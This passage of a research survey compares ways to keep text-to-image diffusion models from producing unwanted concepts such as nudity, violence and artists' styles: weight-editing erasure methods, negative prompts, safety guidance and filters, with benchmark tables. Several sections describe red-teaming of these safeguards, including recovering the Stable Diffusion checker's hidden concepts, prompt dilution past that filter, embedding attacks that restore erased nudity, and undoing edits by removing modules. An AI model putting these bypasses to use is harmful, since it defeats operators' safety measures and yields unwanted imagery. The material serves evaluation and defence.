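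Training uses two copies of the model, one trainable and one frozen. At each step, the trainable copy partly denoises an image from the concept's prompt. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the concept's prompt and once with an empty prompt. The training program computes a target from these two predictions and moves the trainable copy's prediction for the concept's prompt towards it. The method needs only the concept's name, not pictures or captions.

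ESD and a negative prompt give different results when a user asks for the forbidden concept. If the negative prompt is identical to the prompt, guidance collapse leaves the guided prediction at 0.8. A model that has learned ESD's target predicts −0.8 for the same request. If its unconditional prediction is still 0 after training, ordinary guidance at a scale of 7.5 turns −0.8 into −6, whereas the unedited model would give 6. ESD avoids this collapse because it compares the concept with an empty prompt rather than with the user's prompt.

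The weakness is that the target applies only to the prompt used in training, so the result for any other wording depends on how well the training generalises. Gandikota and colleagues tested this by erasing five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", and then asking for the tower by name. It appeared in 79 of 100 images from the original model and in an average of 38 from the edited ones. They conclude that ESD responds to the meaning of a phrase as well as its words. This is partly true, but the edited models still produced the tower almost half as often as the original.

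### Choosing which layers to change

The developer must also choose which weights to train. The cross-attention layers depend directly on the prompt, while the other layers of the U-Net help draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car".

The first version of the method, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, which suits named styles. After it erases van Gogh's style, prompts that name him no longer produce it, and most other pictures change little. The second version, ESD-u, changes the other layers. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase van Gogh's style, it also removed parts of that style from pictures in the styles of other artists.

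For nudity, this wider effect is an advantage, because a prompt can produce a nude image without mentioning nudity. Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, call nudity a "global" concept for this reason. The name of a painter known for nudes may be enough, and an edit tied to the word "nudity" would have little effect on such a prompt. Gandikota and colleagues also used ESD-u to erase objects, with mixed results; in some cases it removed only a distinctive detail, such as the cross on a church, and left the building.

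In *Receler*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue that editing only the weights that process the text may fail when a user rephrases the request. A model edited to erase "car" may still draw a jeep. Kumari and colleagues found that such edits still work after at least small changes in wording. When they edited the cross-attention layers, the misspelling "Van Gough" no longer produced Van Gogh's style, but it did when they edited only the text embedding.

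### Deciding what to draw instead

ESD moves the model away from a concept but doesn't specify what to draw instead, which matters when the rest of the prompt still calls for something sensible. Heng and Soh used ESD-x to erase Brad Pitt, then generated 1,000 images from prompts that named him. A face detector found no face in 35 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for the unedited model.

Kumari and colleagues solve this with an anchor, a broader concept that replaces the erased one. Grumpy Cat becomes a cat, R2D2 becomes a robot and a van Gogh becomes a painting. For Grumpy Cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats and generated 1,000 pictures from them. They then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt and tried two ways of training:

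- **Matching the model's own prediction.** The training program adds noise to a cat picture, and the model predicts that noise once with "cat" in the prompt and once with "Grumpy Cat". Training moves the second prediction towards the first.
- **Matching the real noise.** The model trains in the ordinary way on cat pictures with the caption "Grumpy Cat", so it learns to connect the name with ordinary cats.

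In the running example, if the prediction for the anchor is 0.3, the first method's target is also 0.3, whereas ESD's would be −0.8. Matching the model's own prediction worked faster and did less damage to related concepts. Both methods also include some ordinary training on cats, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat". An earlier attempt trained the model to do badly on pictures of the target concept, but longer training made the images noisier and also damaged related concepts.

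Heng and Soh borrow from continual learning, a field that studies how a network can learn new tasks without losing old ones. They reverse the usual aim, so that the network loses one ability and keeps the rest. Their method combines three parts:

1. It estimates how sensitive the model's output is to each weight and penalises changes to the most sensitive ones.
2. It keeps training the model on images that the original model generated for other concepts. In a test on CIFAR10, leaving this part out raised the FID from about 9 to 126.
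3. It trains the model to connect the erased name with replacement images. For Brad Pitt, these were pictures of "a middle aged man" and, in a second experiment, clowns.

The third part raises the probability of the replacement images rather than directly lowering the probability of the unwanted ones. A diffusion model's training loss gives only a lower bound on an image's probability, so pushing that bound down doesn't guarantee that the probability falls. Heng and Soh prove that a model with the best possible fit to the replacements is no more likely to produce the unwanted images than the original was.

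When Heng and Soh used a middle-aged man as the replacement for Brad Pitt, only 6 percent of the Brad Pitt images had no face. The faces were slightly more recognisable as him than those from ESD, with an average celebrity detector score of 0.075 against 0.020. For nudity, they used "a person wearing clothes" as the replacement. They acknowledge that their method removes specific concepts, such as a person, better than global ones.

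*SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) selects individual weights to change rather than whole layers. It computes how strongly the training loss on images of the concept depends on each weight and, by default, lets only the most influential half change. Training then moves the model's prediction for the concept's prompt towards its prediction for a mismatched prompt, with ordinary training on everything else to limit the damage. In a small model trained on CIFAR10, selecting the weights at random instead led to noisy images, even for classes the model was meant to keep.

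### Calculating the new weights directly

Some methods calculate the new weights with a formula instead of training. A cross-attention layer multiplies the embedding of each word in the prompt by two weight matrices. The first gives a key, which determines which parts of the image the word affects. The second gives a value, the information those parts receive. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) uses a formula to find new matrices that give an erased concept the keys and values of a replacement. The replacement might be "art" for an artist, and it is the empty prompt for nudity.

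Unified Concept Editing (UCE) also takes a list of concepts to preserve. With W for the new matrix, W₀ for the old one, *c* for the embedding of an erased concept, *c\** for that of its replacement and *p* for that of a preserved concept, it minimises:

sum over erased concepts of ‖W*c* − W₀*c\**‖² + sum over preserved concepts of ‖W*p* − W₀*p*‖²

This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, so its solution is a formula:

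W = (Σ W₀*c\*c*ᵀ + Σ W₀*pp*ᵀ)(Σ *cc*ᵀ + Σ *pp*ᵀ)⁻¹

A toy case with single numbers in place of embeddings and matrices shows how an edit can erase one concept incompletely and also weaken another that it should preserve. Let the old weight be 0.8, the erased concept 1, its replacement 0 and one preserved concept 0.5. The formula gives a new weight of (0 + 0.8 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.16. The output for the erased concept falls from 0.8 to 0.16 instead of the intended 0, and the output for the preserved concept falls from 0.4 to 0.08. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, so two concepts usually overlap only in part and both errors are smaller.

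Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that a concept erased with UCE can be recovered. After UCE erased nudity, the prompt "nudity" produced landscapes and other unrelated pictures. Gong and colleagues then looked for a different embedding that would produce nearly the same keys and values in the edited model as "nudity" had in the original. This embedding can also be calculated with a formula, which in the toy case means solving 0.16 × *c′* = 0.8, so *c′* = 5. When they put the embedding calculated for the actual model into the edited model, it generated nude images again.

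Someone who can only enter prompts couldn't repeat this experiment, because it fed an embedding directly into the U-Net, and that embedding may not match any text. But the experiment still weakens the claim that changing the weights removes a concept permanently, because UCE had changed how the model responded to the word "nudity" while the rest of the U-Net could still generate naked bodies.

RECE also erases the newly found embedding and repeats the search, three times for nudity and once for a style. Erasing these embeddings without changing them first badly damaged unrelated images. RECE adds a penalty that keeps the embeddings small, because erasing an embedding of zero would change nothing. The whole process takes three seconds.

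### Erasing many concepts at once

A developer who accepts requests from artists may have hundreds of names to erase. UCE could erase about 100 artists before image quality suffered, but at 500 the images were much worse. In *SPEED*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute the decline to the compromise in the least-squares formula. Each erased concept disturbs the preserved ones a little, and the errors add up.

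SPEED avoids the compromise by allowing only edits that don't affect the preserved concepts. Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the weights are 0.8 and 0. A preserved concept at (1, 0) and an unwanted one at (1, 1) both give an output of 0.8. Changing the second weight to −0.8 brings the unwanted concept's output to 0. The preserved concept's output stays at 0.8 because the second number in its embedding is 0.

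Each additional preserved concept can remove one of these harmless directions. If (0, 1) were also on the list, no harmless change would remain. Li and colleagues therefore estimate how much the erasure would disturb each concept on the list and drop those it would disturb less than average. They report erasing 100 celebrities in five seconds.

*MACE* deals with a different problem, which is that the text encoder spreads information about a word across the rest of the prompt. In one demonstration, the embedding for "puppy" was gone and a marker for the end of the text stood in its place, yet the model still drew a puppy. The method has three stages:

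1. A least-squares edit changes the words around the target. For "airplane", it gives them the keys and values that they would have if the prompt said "sky" instead. The keys and values of "airplane" itself don't change yet.
2. Each concept gets its own LoRA, a small pair of matrices that adjusts a larger one. A segmentation program outlines the object in eight generated images, and training reduces the attention between the concept's name and the outlined area.
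3. Another least-squares calculation merges all the LoRAs into one set of weights. Simply averaging them makes them interfere with one another.

The second stage trains mainly on later denoising steps. In the early steps, a portrait of Paul Walker is only a vague face that could become Paul Wesley, so training on those steps could damage the model's images of other people named Paul. Focusing on later steps helps little when the erased names have no words in common.

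Kim and Qi list a method that handles even more edits, EMCID, which can make over 1,000. However, *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) leaves MACE out of its comparison because training MACE's LoRAs depends on a diffusion process, which autoregressive image models don't have. It uses UCE instead, along with LocoEdit, which applies a similar formula only to the layers most responsible for a concept. *Empty SPACE* (2026) refines UCE by repeating its calculation to produce a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero.

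### Training against attempts to recover the concept

Another response to incomplete erasure is to search for prompts that bring the concept back and train the model to resist them. Huang and colleagues do this with Receler, which adds a small module called an eraser after each cross-attention layer. Together, the erasers are 0.37 percent of the size of the U-Net. Receler trains them to match the output of negative guidance, using the same formula as ESD.

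Training alternates between two steps. First, the program keeps the erasers fixed and searches for an addition to the prompt that makes the model predict the same noise as the original model does for the concept. This addition is a list of numbers rather than words, so it isn't limited to what a user could type. Then the program keeps the addition fixed and trains the erasers to counter it. Throughout, a penalty limits the erasers' changes to parts of the image that have little to do with the concept, as measured by the cross-attention for the concept's name.

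Receler's design weakens the argument about published models. The original weights remain in the file, so someone who deletes the erasers gets the original model back. Deleting them means editing the model's code, which takes more effort than omitting a negative prompt but requires no training.

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) presents AdvUnlearn, which searches for adversarial prompts during the training that erases the concept. Adding this search made ordinary images much worse, so the method also trains on a selected set of harmless prompts to preserve quality. AdvUnlearn resisted attacks better when it changed the text encoder than when it changed the U-Net. The resulting encoder also works in other diffusion models without further training.

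Because a developer can install the new encoder by swapping one component, anyone with the model's weights can undo the change by swapping the old encoder back in. The U-Net, which draws the image, is unchanged.

### Editing the text encoder or a single block

Editing the text encoder has become more precise since then. Earlier research traced the visual features of objects and styles to the first block of the CLIP encoder. Diff-QuickFix edits one matrix in that block, for example to make "Van Gogh" mean "painting". Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) found that the method works less well for nudity in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*. On a subset of I2P, Diff-QuickFix cut the share of nude images from 25 to 7 percent, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 0.310 to 0.273. Pushing the output of the first block in random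 directions nearly eliminated the nudity, but the CLIP score fell to 0.187.

Lee and colleagues explain this by the encoder's structure, in which the early blocks hold basic features that many concepts share and the later ones combine them into a specific meaning. Their method, HiRM, therefore changes only the weights of the first block but measures the result at the last. Training moves the final representation of a concept either in a random direction or towards a broader category.

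Nudity has no obvious broader category, so HiRM uses a technique from the Ring-A-Bell attack. It finds the direction that represents nudity by comparing the encoder's output for phrases such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment". HiRM then subtracts this direction, which the attack uses to bring the concept back.

Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, edit a single cross-attention block of the U-Net. They argue that earlier methods damage unrelated concepts because one neuron often takes part in representing several. They separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a block's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as nudity or a cartoon style. The method works as follows:

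1. It runs prompts with and without the concept and scores each feature by how much larger its share of the activity is when the concept is present. It selects the block that contains the highest-scoring feature.
2. It multiplies the strongest feature by a negative number, and does the same less forcefully to any other feature with at least 20 percent of the top score.
3. It converts the altered features back into the output that the block should have produced, and trains the block to produce that output. The block also trains on prompts without the concept, for which its output should stay the same.

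The number of features that must be suppressed to remove a concept varies. Suppressing one feature removed nudity in the reported examples, but suppressing any one of the five most active features for "church" left the church in place.

Earlier researchers had used sparse autoencoders as an inference-time control, altering features while the model generated an image. Xiahou and colleagues train the same kind of correction into the weights and then discard the autoencoder. ESD similarly trained the effect of negative guidance into the weights three years earlier.

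They claim less for the result than Gandikota and colleagues did in their abstract. Their threat model for published weights covers attacks that take little effort, such as removing an added module. They write that the provider "does not bear responsibility" for what happens after someone modifies the weights, so they don't promise to prevent retraining.

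## The case for filtering prompts and finished images

Weight edits and negative prompts are meant to prevent an unwanted concept from appearing by changing how the model generates images. An image filter instead uses a classifier to check the finished image before the user receives it, so it can catch nudity whether it came from an explicit request, a harmless-looking prompt or chance variation in the random seed.

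A filter also leaves permitted images unchanged, whereas an edit to the weights can alter any picture the model makes, including pictures unrelated to the erased concept.

The filter is also separate from the model, so an operator can add a word to a list or retrain a classifier without changing the image generator, keep the same filter when a new model arrives, and apply different rules for children or for different countries. A prompt filter also saves the computation needed to generate a forbidden image, whereas an image filter can only discard the image after it is generated.

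Filters can also work alongside the other methods. Schramowski and colleagues recommend using Stable Diffusion's own filter with the strongest setting of SLD for sensitive uses, such as applications for children.

### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

The public release of Stable Diffusion in 2022 included an image filter called the safety checker, but no explanation of how it worked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked it out from the source code:

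1. CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into an embedding.
2. The program measures the cosine similarity between this embedding and three fixed embeddings for "special care" concepts. If the picture is close to any of them, the program lowers the thresholds used in the next step.
3. It then compares the picture with 17 more fixed embeddings, which CLIP's text encoder made from descriptions of unwanted concepts. Each has its own threshold.
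4. If any of the 17 similarities is above its threshold, the user gets a black image.

Comparing a picture with a concept described in text can work because CLIP's training places a picture and a matching caption close together. If the threshold for one concept is 0.20, a picture with a similarity of 0.19 passes, unless it is also close to a special care concept that lowers the threshold to 0.18.

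The developers published the 20 embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words with a dictionary attack, computing embeddings for a long list of candidate words and looking for matches. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found very close matches for the other two. All 17 concern nudity or sex, and the three special care concepts describe children.

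The safety checker therefore didn't cover violence or gore. The special care concepts only lower the thresholds for sexual content, so violent pictures of children passed as well.

Even some sexual images passed the filter. A prompt for a naked man on a billboard above a street produced explicit pictures that got through about half the time. Rando and colleagues call this prompt dilution. CLIP represents the whole picture with one embedding, so unrelated details move it away from the embedding for "nudity". In a simplified case, a picture that contains only nudity has the embedding (1, 0, 0, 0) and a similarity of 1 to the nudity concept. Adding three equally prominent, unrelated things changes the embedding to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and lowers the similarity to 0.5, although the nudity is still there. Checking each part of the picture separately might solve this.

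The checker also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 images, none of them explicit. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". Their audit consists of examples like these, so it doesn't give an overall error rate.

The Stable Diffusion team told Rando and colleagues that it had hidden the words to avoid exposing users to explicit content. The researchers accept this as a valid concern but think secrecy did more harm, because an operator who doesn't know that the checker ignores violence has no reason to add a filter for it. Most of these faults are specific to this checker, and a developer could fix them without changing the image model.

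### Why the wording of a prompt is a poor guide

A prompt filter can be a list of banned words or a classifier trained on text. People who argue against word lists usually cite the toxicity scorer that flagged only about 1.5 percent of I2P prompts. Schramowski and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a prompt's toxicity and the images it produced.

For *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) generated one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and labelled the images by hand. Their results imply that a filter blocking prompts with a toxicity score of at least 0.5 would have stopped about 71 prompts, of which about 34 (0.72 percent of the full set) had produced unsafe images. The filter would have passed about 2,030 other prompts (43.16 percent of the full set) that had also produced unsafe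 images.

The same team tested 500 highly toxic sentences from the online forum 4chan. Three quarters of the resulting images were safe, because an insult or an opinion often doesn't describe anything a model can draw. The toxicity filter would have blocked all 500 sentences.

However, a toxicity scorer is an unfair stand-in for a word list because it looks for offensive language, and a word like "blood" isn't offensive. A list designed for image prompts might do better on I2P.

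Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, built such a list for their own benchmark of 6,432 prompts in 14 risk categories. They included the 20 most frequent risky words for most categories, and every name for politicians, company logos and cartoon characters. The list caught 92.9 percent of the prompts.

That figure greatly overstates how well the list would work on new prompts, because the list was tested on the same prompts its words came from. Language models had also rewritten those prompts to state the risk clearly. For bloody images and drug crimes, a single word was enough to catch about 90 percent of the prompts. I2P is close to the opposite extreme, since its prompts were chosen for their images rather than their wording. How well a word list works in practice depends on which set real requests resemble more.

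### How accurate newer image classifiers are

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often image classifiers detected the risky pictures in their benchmark. They compared Q16 and a pornography detector, both built on CLIP, with multimodal language models, which can answer questions about a picture. The table gives detection rates in percent for four of the 14 categories and the average across all 14.

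| Classifier | Explicit pornography | Weapons and conflict | Illegal trade | Cartoon characters | Average of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography detector | 97.8 | 2.6 | 22.7 | 0.5 | 17.1 |
| Q16 | 10.5 | 79.2 | 21.4 | 10.3 | 47.9 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 3B, given category definitions | 97.4 | 77.2 | 2.4 | 52.4 | 71.0 |
| InternVL 2.5 32B, given category definitions | 98.8 | 82.6 | 2.8 | 84.8 | 76.1 |
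| Qwen 2.5-VL 3B, told what to look for in each picture | 95.2 | 96.2 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 91.8 |

The low averages for the two older classifiers come mainly from categories they weren't designed to detect. The multimodal models cover more categories, but a general definition of illegal trade didn't give them enough information to recognize it. The last row isn't a realistic estimate of a filter's performance, because the instructions came from human notes on what made each prompt's images risky, which an operator wouldn't have for a new request. The table also covers only risky pictures, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 percent.

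False alarms depend partly on how strict the operator makes the filter. One classifier tended to be conservative and another more sensitive in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the hand-labelled study. In the earlier version, the sensitive classifier sometimes labelled a picture disturbing because the diffusion model had drawn a face badly. Classifiers and people disagreed most about abstract and artistic images.

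Some pictures are offensive only in certain places. For *CuRSE-Bench*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 10,709 prompts for everyday scenes that contain a gesture, symbol or code with a harmful meaning in one of six regions. Native speakers confirmed each prompt's harmful meaning. When the team tested five image generators with their default filters on a subset of these prompts, 96.3 percent got past both the text filter and the image filter.

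The high rate is unsurprising, since Jang and colleagues wrote the prompts to look harmless to anyone without local knowledge. They then tried a separate set of moderation models, which blocked 78 percent of the prompts about privacy but only 37 percent of those about religion. The privacy prompts often still contained telltale words, while the harm in the religion prompts usually came from a symbol.

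Weight editing wouldn't easily solve this problem either, because a developer would first have to know which symbols to erase. An edit would also remove a symbol for everyone, including people in countries where it is harmless, whereas an operator can use a different filter in each country.

### Scoring a filter beside an erasure method

A filter can err by passing an unsafe image or by blocking a harmless one. Benchmarks of unsafe prompts measure only the first kind of error.

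Wrongful blocks matter more when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 would lead to an unsafe image. A filter that catches 95 percent of these and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest would stop 95 unsafe images and 999 harmless ones, so more than 90 percent of its blocks would be mistakes.

If researchers calculate FID and CLIP scores only from the images that pass a filter, the filter will seem to do almost no damage, however many harmless requests it refuses. A fair comparison with an erasure method requires running the filter on the same harmless captions used to test that method's image quality and reporting how many it blocks.

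Filters also respond to a risky request with a refusal or a black square, while a successful edit or safety guidance returns a safe picture. The attack success rate counts both outcomes as failed attacks. They may be equally good when someone demands pornography, and a refusal at least makes clear what happened. But many I2P prompts look innocent, and people who write such prompts probably want a picture.

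In the "[country] body" test, Stable Diffusion produced nudity most often for Japan. Even a perfect filter would therefore block more than twice as many images for Japan as for the average country, and the model's bias would still affect users. SLD can return a clothed figure instead. An operator could also have the filter trigger a retry with another seed, but if 75 percent of images are nude, it takes four attempts on average to get one that isn't.

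A comparison of filters with erasure methods should therefore report at least these results for each method:

- the share of risky prompts that still lead to an unsafe image
- the share of harmless prompts that lead to a refusal or a spoiled picture
- the share of risky prompts that lead to a safe picture matching the rest of the request

A fair comparison also needs to count images the same way for every method. Zhang and colleagues generate two images per prompt and count the prompt as risky if either is unsafe. If each image has an independent 50 percent chance of getting past a filter, the score is 75 percent by this rule and 50 percent if every image counts separately. The judge must also be a different classifier from the filter, so that the filter isn't evaluated against its own classifications.

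### Filters and weight edits on the same prompts

Few studies run filters and erasure methods on the same prompts. The earlier study by Chen and colleagues lists the safety checker among the methods for removing unsafe content but leaves it out of the main results. Zhang and colleagues test both kinds of method on T2I-RiskyPrompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 but report them separately.

The unmodified model scores the same in both sets of results for political figures and cartoon characters, so the prompts are probably the same. The table gives the percentage of prompts that led to a risky image, counting blocked images as safe.

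| Method | Political figures | Cartoon characters |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 91.4 | 82.6 |
| Word list | 17.8 | 3.0 |
| Text classifier | 30.7 | 58.8 |
| Pornography detector | 91.2 | 82.3 |
| Q16 | 75.7 | 79.0 |
| All four filters together | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| UCE | 23.9 | 54.5 |
| SPEED | 20.1 | 85.4 |

The word list did best, but it contained every name in the prompts. This was less of an unfair advantage for named characters, because a developer also has to supply the names to erase them from the weights. The cartoon prompts were especially easy for a list because the instructions for writing them asked for the character's name. Two methods that retrain the model did better on copyrighted characters than UCE or SPEED. MACE reduced the figure to 28.1 percent, and TRCE, which changes how the model handles both text and images, to 15.7 percent.

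Violence is a better test of an ordinary filter, because nobody built Q16, an image classifier published in 2022, from these prompts. With Q16, the share of prompts that led to a risky image fell from 84.6 to 36.5 percent for weapons and from 67.6 to 18.0 percent for blood. Three methods that edit the model's weights removed roughly as much violence. For violence as a whole, they cut the share from 74.2 percent to 37.5 percent (UCE), 36.4 percent (SPEED) and 20.0 percent (RECE).

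However, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the weight edits on image quality but didn't run the filters on harmless prompts. Their results can't show whether the word list would block a news illustration of a president, or whether Q16 would reject too many ordinary pictures. (Their printed average for the text classifier, 17.0 percent, is also wrong. The 14 categories average 24.7 percent.)

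### What developers use

Developers seem to combine several safeguards, though the available accounts come from outside researchers, and some are inferred from a model's images rather than from its maker's statements. According to Chen and colleagues, DALL·E 3, OpenAI's 2023 image model, has separate classifiers for concepts such as pornography and violence, and OpenAI says it also filtered the training data. Rando and colleagues noted in 2022 that an earlier version of DALL·E also filtered prompts, but that OpenAI hadn't published exactly which concepts it blocked.

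Zhang and colleagues found signs that some models with public weights have safety measures built into the model itself. Only 20.8 percent of sexually explicit prompts produced a risky image in PixArt-alpha, compared with 97.6 percent in Stable Diffusion 1.4. But PixArt-alpha still produced risky images for 92.8 percent of prompts about weapons. They suspect that PixArt's developers changed the weights specifically to suppress pornography, and they saw similar but weaker signs in Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.

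Not every hosted service uses the filter that comes with a model. When Schramowski and colleagues tried the image generator on Lexica, it produced pictures they knew the safety checker would have blocked.

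## Which method removes more when nobody is attacking

Most people who use an image model aren't trying to defeat its safeguards, but some of their prompts name an unwanted concept or produce it by accident. Neither negative prompts nor weight edits consistently remove more on these prompts. Negative prompts do well when a prompt leads to nudity or violence without clearly asking for it. Weight edits do better with named objects and people. Studies of artists' styles have conflicting results.

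### Nudity

Jain and colleagues tested most of the methods described so far on I2P, using the same nudity detector for all of them. The last column converts their percentages into image counts out of 4,703.

| Method | Share of images with nudity (%) | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 17.8 | 837 |
| SLD Medium | 3.95 | 186 |
| ESD | 2.87 | 135 |
| SLD Max | 1.74 | 82 |
| MACE | 1.51 | 71 |
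| SAFREE | 1.45 | 68 |
| UCE | 0.87 | 41 |
| Negative prompt | 0.74 | 35 |
| RECE | 0.72 | 34 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.26 | 12 |
| SalUn | 0.02 | 1 |

The negative prompt, UCE and RECE are too close to rank. ESD left almost four times as many nude images as the negative prompt. AdvUnlearn and SalUn left fewer than the negative prompt, but SalUn also made image quality much worse.

The ESD figure is credible because it agrees with the developers' own result. Gandikota and colleagues reported that ESD cut the number of flagged images from 796 to 134, or 2.8 percent of the prompts. They left the negative prompt out of this nudity test, though they used one as a baseline for artists' styles. Their appendix lists the nudity baselines as SLD at three strengths and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Readers of the 2023 paper therefore couldn't tell that a negative prompt might remove more nudity than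 ESD.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* reports in its main text that ESD removes more nudity than SLD across all the body parts counted, but the results in its appendix are less favourable to ESD. On the sexual prompts in I2P, Q16 and NudeNet together flagged 35 percent of images from the unmodified model, 16 percent from ESD, 14 percent from SLD Medium and 6 percent from SLD Max. At ten times the usual erasure strength, ESD was still at 8 percent.

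Jain and colleagues' choice of wording may have given the negative prompt an advantage. Its eight terms closely match what the detector is designed to find, whereas the published recipe for ESD uses only "nudity". The later benchmark by Chen and colleagues removes this advantage by giving every text-based method the same words. They scored the results using a model that answers questions about pictures. With only the word "nudity", the negative prompt removed 82 percent of the nude images on I2P, ESD 72 percent and UCE 49 percent. With "sex", "seductive" and "genitalia" added, the figures were 83, 64 and 65 percent. The negative prompt therefore still removed the most when the wording was equal, although its lead over ESD was fairly small with one word.

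SLD Max removed 94 to 97 percent in the same test, far more than the negative prompt, but it did worse than the negative prompt in the test by Jain and colleagues. The list of terms may explain this too, because only a few terms on SLD's default list concern nudity. If Jain and colleagues kept the default, SLD was steering away from many things unrelated to the test.

The choice of word can matter a great deal, even within one topic. Chen and colleagues tested single words as negative prompts on sets of about 20 images. "Nudity" removed every unsafe image from prompts about nudity and 60 percent of those from prompts about genitalia. "Genitalia" removed only 15 percent of the images from prompts about nudity. An operator who picks the wrong word could conclude that negative prompts hardly work.

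### When the prompt asks for nudity openly

Most I2P prompts don't mention nudity, which seems to help the negative prompt. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues also includes 30 prompts made by inserting explicit phrases into a fixed template, with 20 images for each. On these, ESD removed 78 to 81 percent of the nude images, while the negative prompt removed 68 to 73 percent. The model, the judge and the erased words were the same as in the I2P test, so the change in ranking probably comes from the prompts. But 30 prompts on three topics is a small set.

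In *Six-CD*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) found the same reversal with more prompts. Because most I2P prompts rarely produce anything unsafe, they collected prompts from I2P and three other sources and kept only the 1,539 that produced nudity in at least four images out of five. On this set, nudity appeared in 81 percent of images from the unmodified model, 21 percent with a negative prompt, 12 percent with ESD, 11 percent with UCE and 4 percent with MACE, with error margins of about one percentage point.

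One of the sources was the MMA-Diffusion attack, so some of these prompts are adversarial, and the set isn't a clean sample of what ordinary users write. The agreement with the template prompts, which nobody designed as an attack, makes the result more convincing. (The paper's results for SLD on nudity are unreliable, because two of its tables differ by a factor of about three.)

The ranking for nudity thus depends on what users ask for. A negative prompt is among the best methods for preventing nude images that nobody requested, but UCE or MACE removes more when users often ask for nudity outright.

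All of these methods did better than retraining on filtered data. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained on such data, produced only 12 percent fewer nude images than version 1.4 on I2P and 4 percent fewer across all four prompt sets.

### Violence and horror

Chen and colleagues also tested violence and horror, both separately and together with nudity. The table shows the percentage of unsafe I2P images that each method removed, so higher is better. SalUn learns from images rather than words, and its figures come from training on 1,000 images per topic, or 600 images for the combined test.

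| Method | Nudity | Violence | Horror | All three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD Max | 97 | 99 | 90 | 92 |
| Negative prompt | 83 | 95 | 74 | 74 |
| SLD Medium | 67 | 88 | 68 | 60 |
| AdvUnlearn | 72 | 94 | 45 | 71 |
| SalUn | 97 | 95 | 46 | 62 |
| UCE | 65 | 65 | 5 | 23 |
| ESD | 64 | 18 | 2 | 6 |

The gap between steering and weight editing is widest for horror. Chen and colleagues suggest that horror depends on mood and symbols rather than on particular things in the picture. MACE, which outlines the unwanted object during training, did especially badly. With 20 training images, it produced 15 percent more horror images on I2P than the unmodified model.

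They conclude that methods that act during sampling remove more than those that change the weights. The table supports this, but the result partly reflects how they used the weight edits. They kept the settings recommended in the original papers, and they acknowledge that ESD in particular depends on settings chosen for each concept. ESD's developers got a better result for violence by erasing SLD's whole list of 20 terms at once. On the violence prompts in I2P, the share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged fell from 43 to 24 percent, a cut of about 44 percent. The two evaluations used different judges, but tuning ESD for violence would probably give a larger cut than the benchmark's 18 percent. The benchmark's figure is still useful to anyone without time for tuning, because the negative prompt needed none.

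Ren and colleagues also found a narrower lead for the negative prompt on harmful content, which includes violence, suicide and harassment. They again kept only prompts that reliably produced such content. Q16 flagged 77 percent of the unmodified model's images, compared with 45 percent with a negative prompt, 51 percent with ESD and 54 percent with UCE. SLD and MACE did better, at 31 and 27 percent. No method came close to removing harmful content, perhaps because a short list of words can't cover all the ways a picture can be harmful.

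### Artists' styles

Weight editing with ESD clearly removed the most when Gandikota and colleagues had people rate whether images were by a given artist. The prompts directly named four modern artists and the Japanese series "Ajin: Demi-Human", as in "Art by [artist]". The negative prompt was the artist's name, and SLD ran at Medium strength with the name in place of its list of unsafe terms. The average rating fell from 3.21 out of 5 for the unmodified model to 1.12 ± 0.06 with ESD, 2.00 ± 0.14 with SLD and 2.22 ± 0.16 with the negative prompt. ESD's lead is far too large to be chance, while SLD and the negative prompt are about level.

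Jain and colleagues got almost the opposite result when they asked GPT-4o to identify the style of each image. The table shows the percentage of images in which GPT-4o still recognised the erased artist.

| Method | Vincent van Gogh | Kelly McKernan |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100 | 70 |
| ESD | 100 | 81 |
| UCE | 80 | 55 |
| RECE | 75 | 30 |
| SAFREE | 53 | 10 |
| Negative prompt | 47 | 25 |

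Van Gogh's fame can't explain the disagreement, since the rater study also included Kelly McKernan, a contemporary illustrator. Small samples explain only part of it. The percentages look like fractions of 20 images or fewer (47.36 percent is 9 out of 19, and 81.25 percent is 13 out of 16), so the gap between UCE and the negative prompt could be partly luck, but the gap between ESD and the negative prompt is too large for that.

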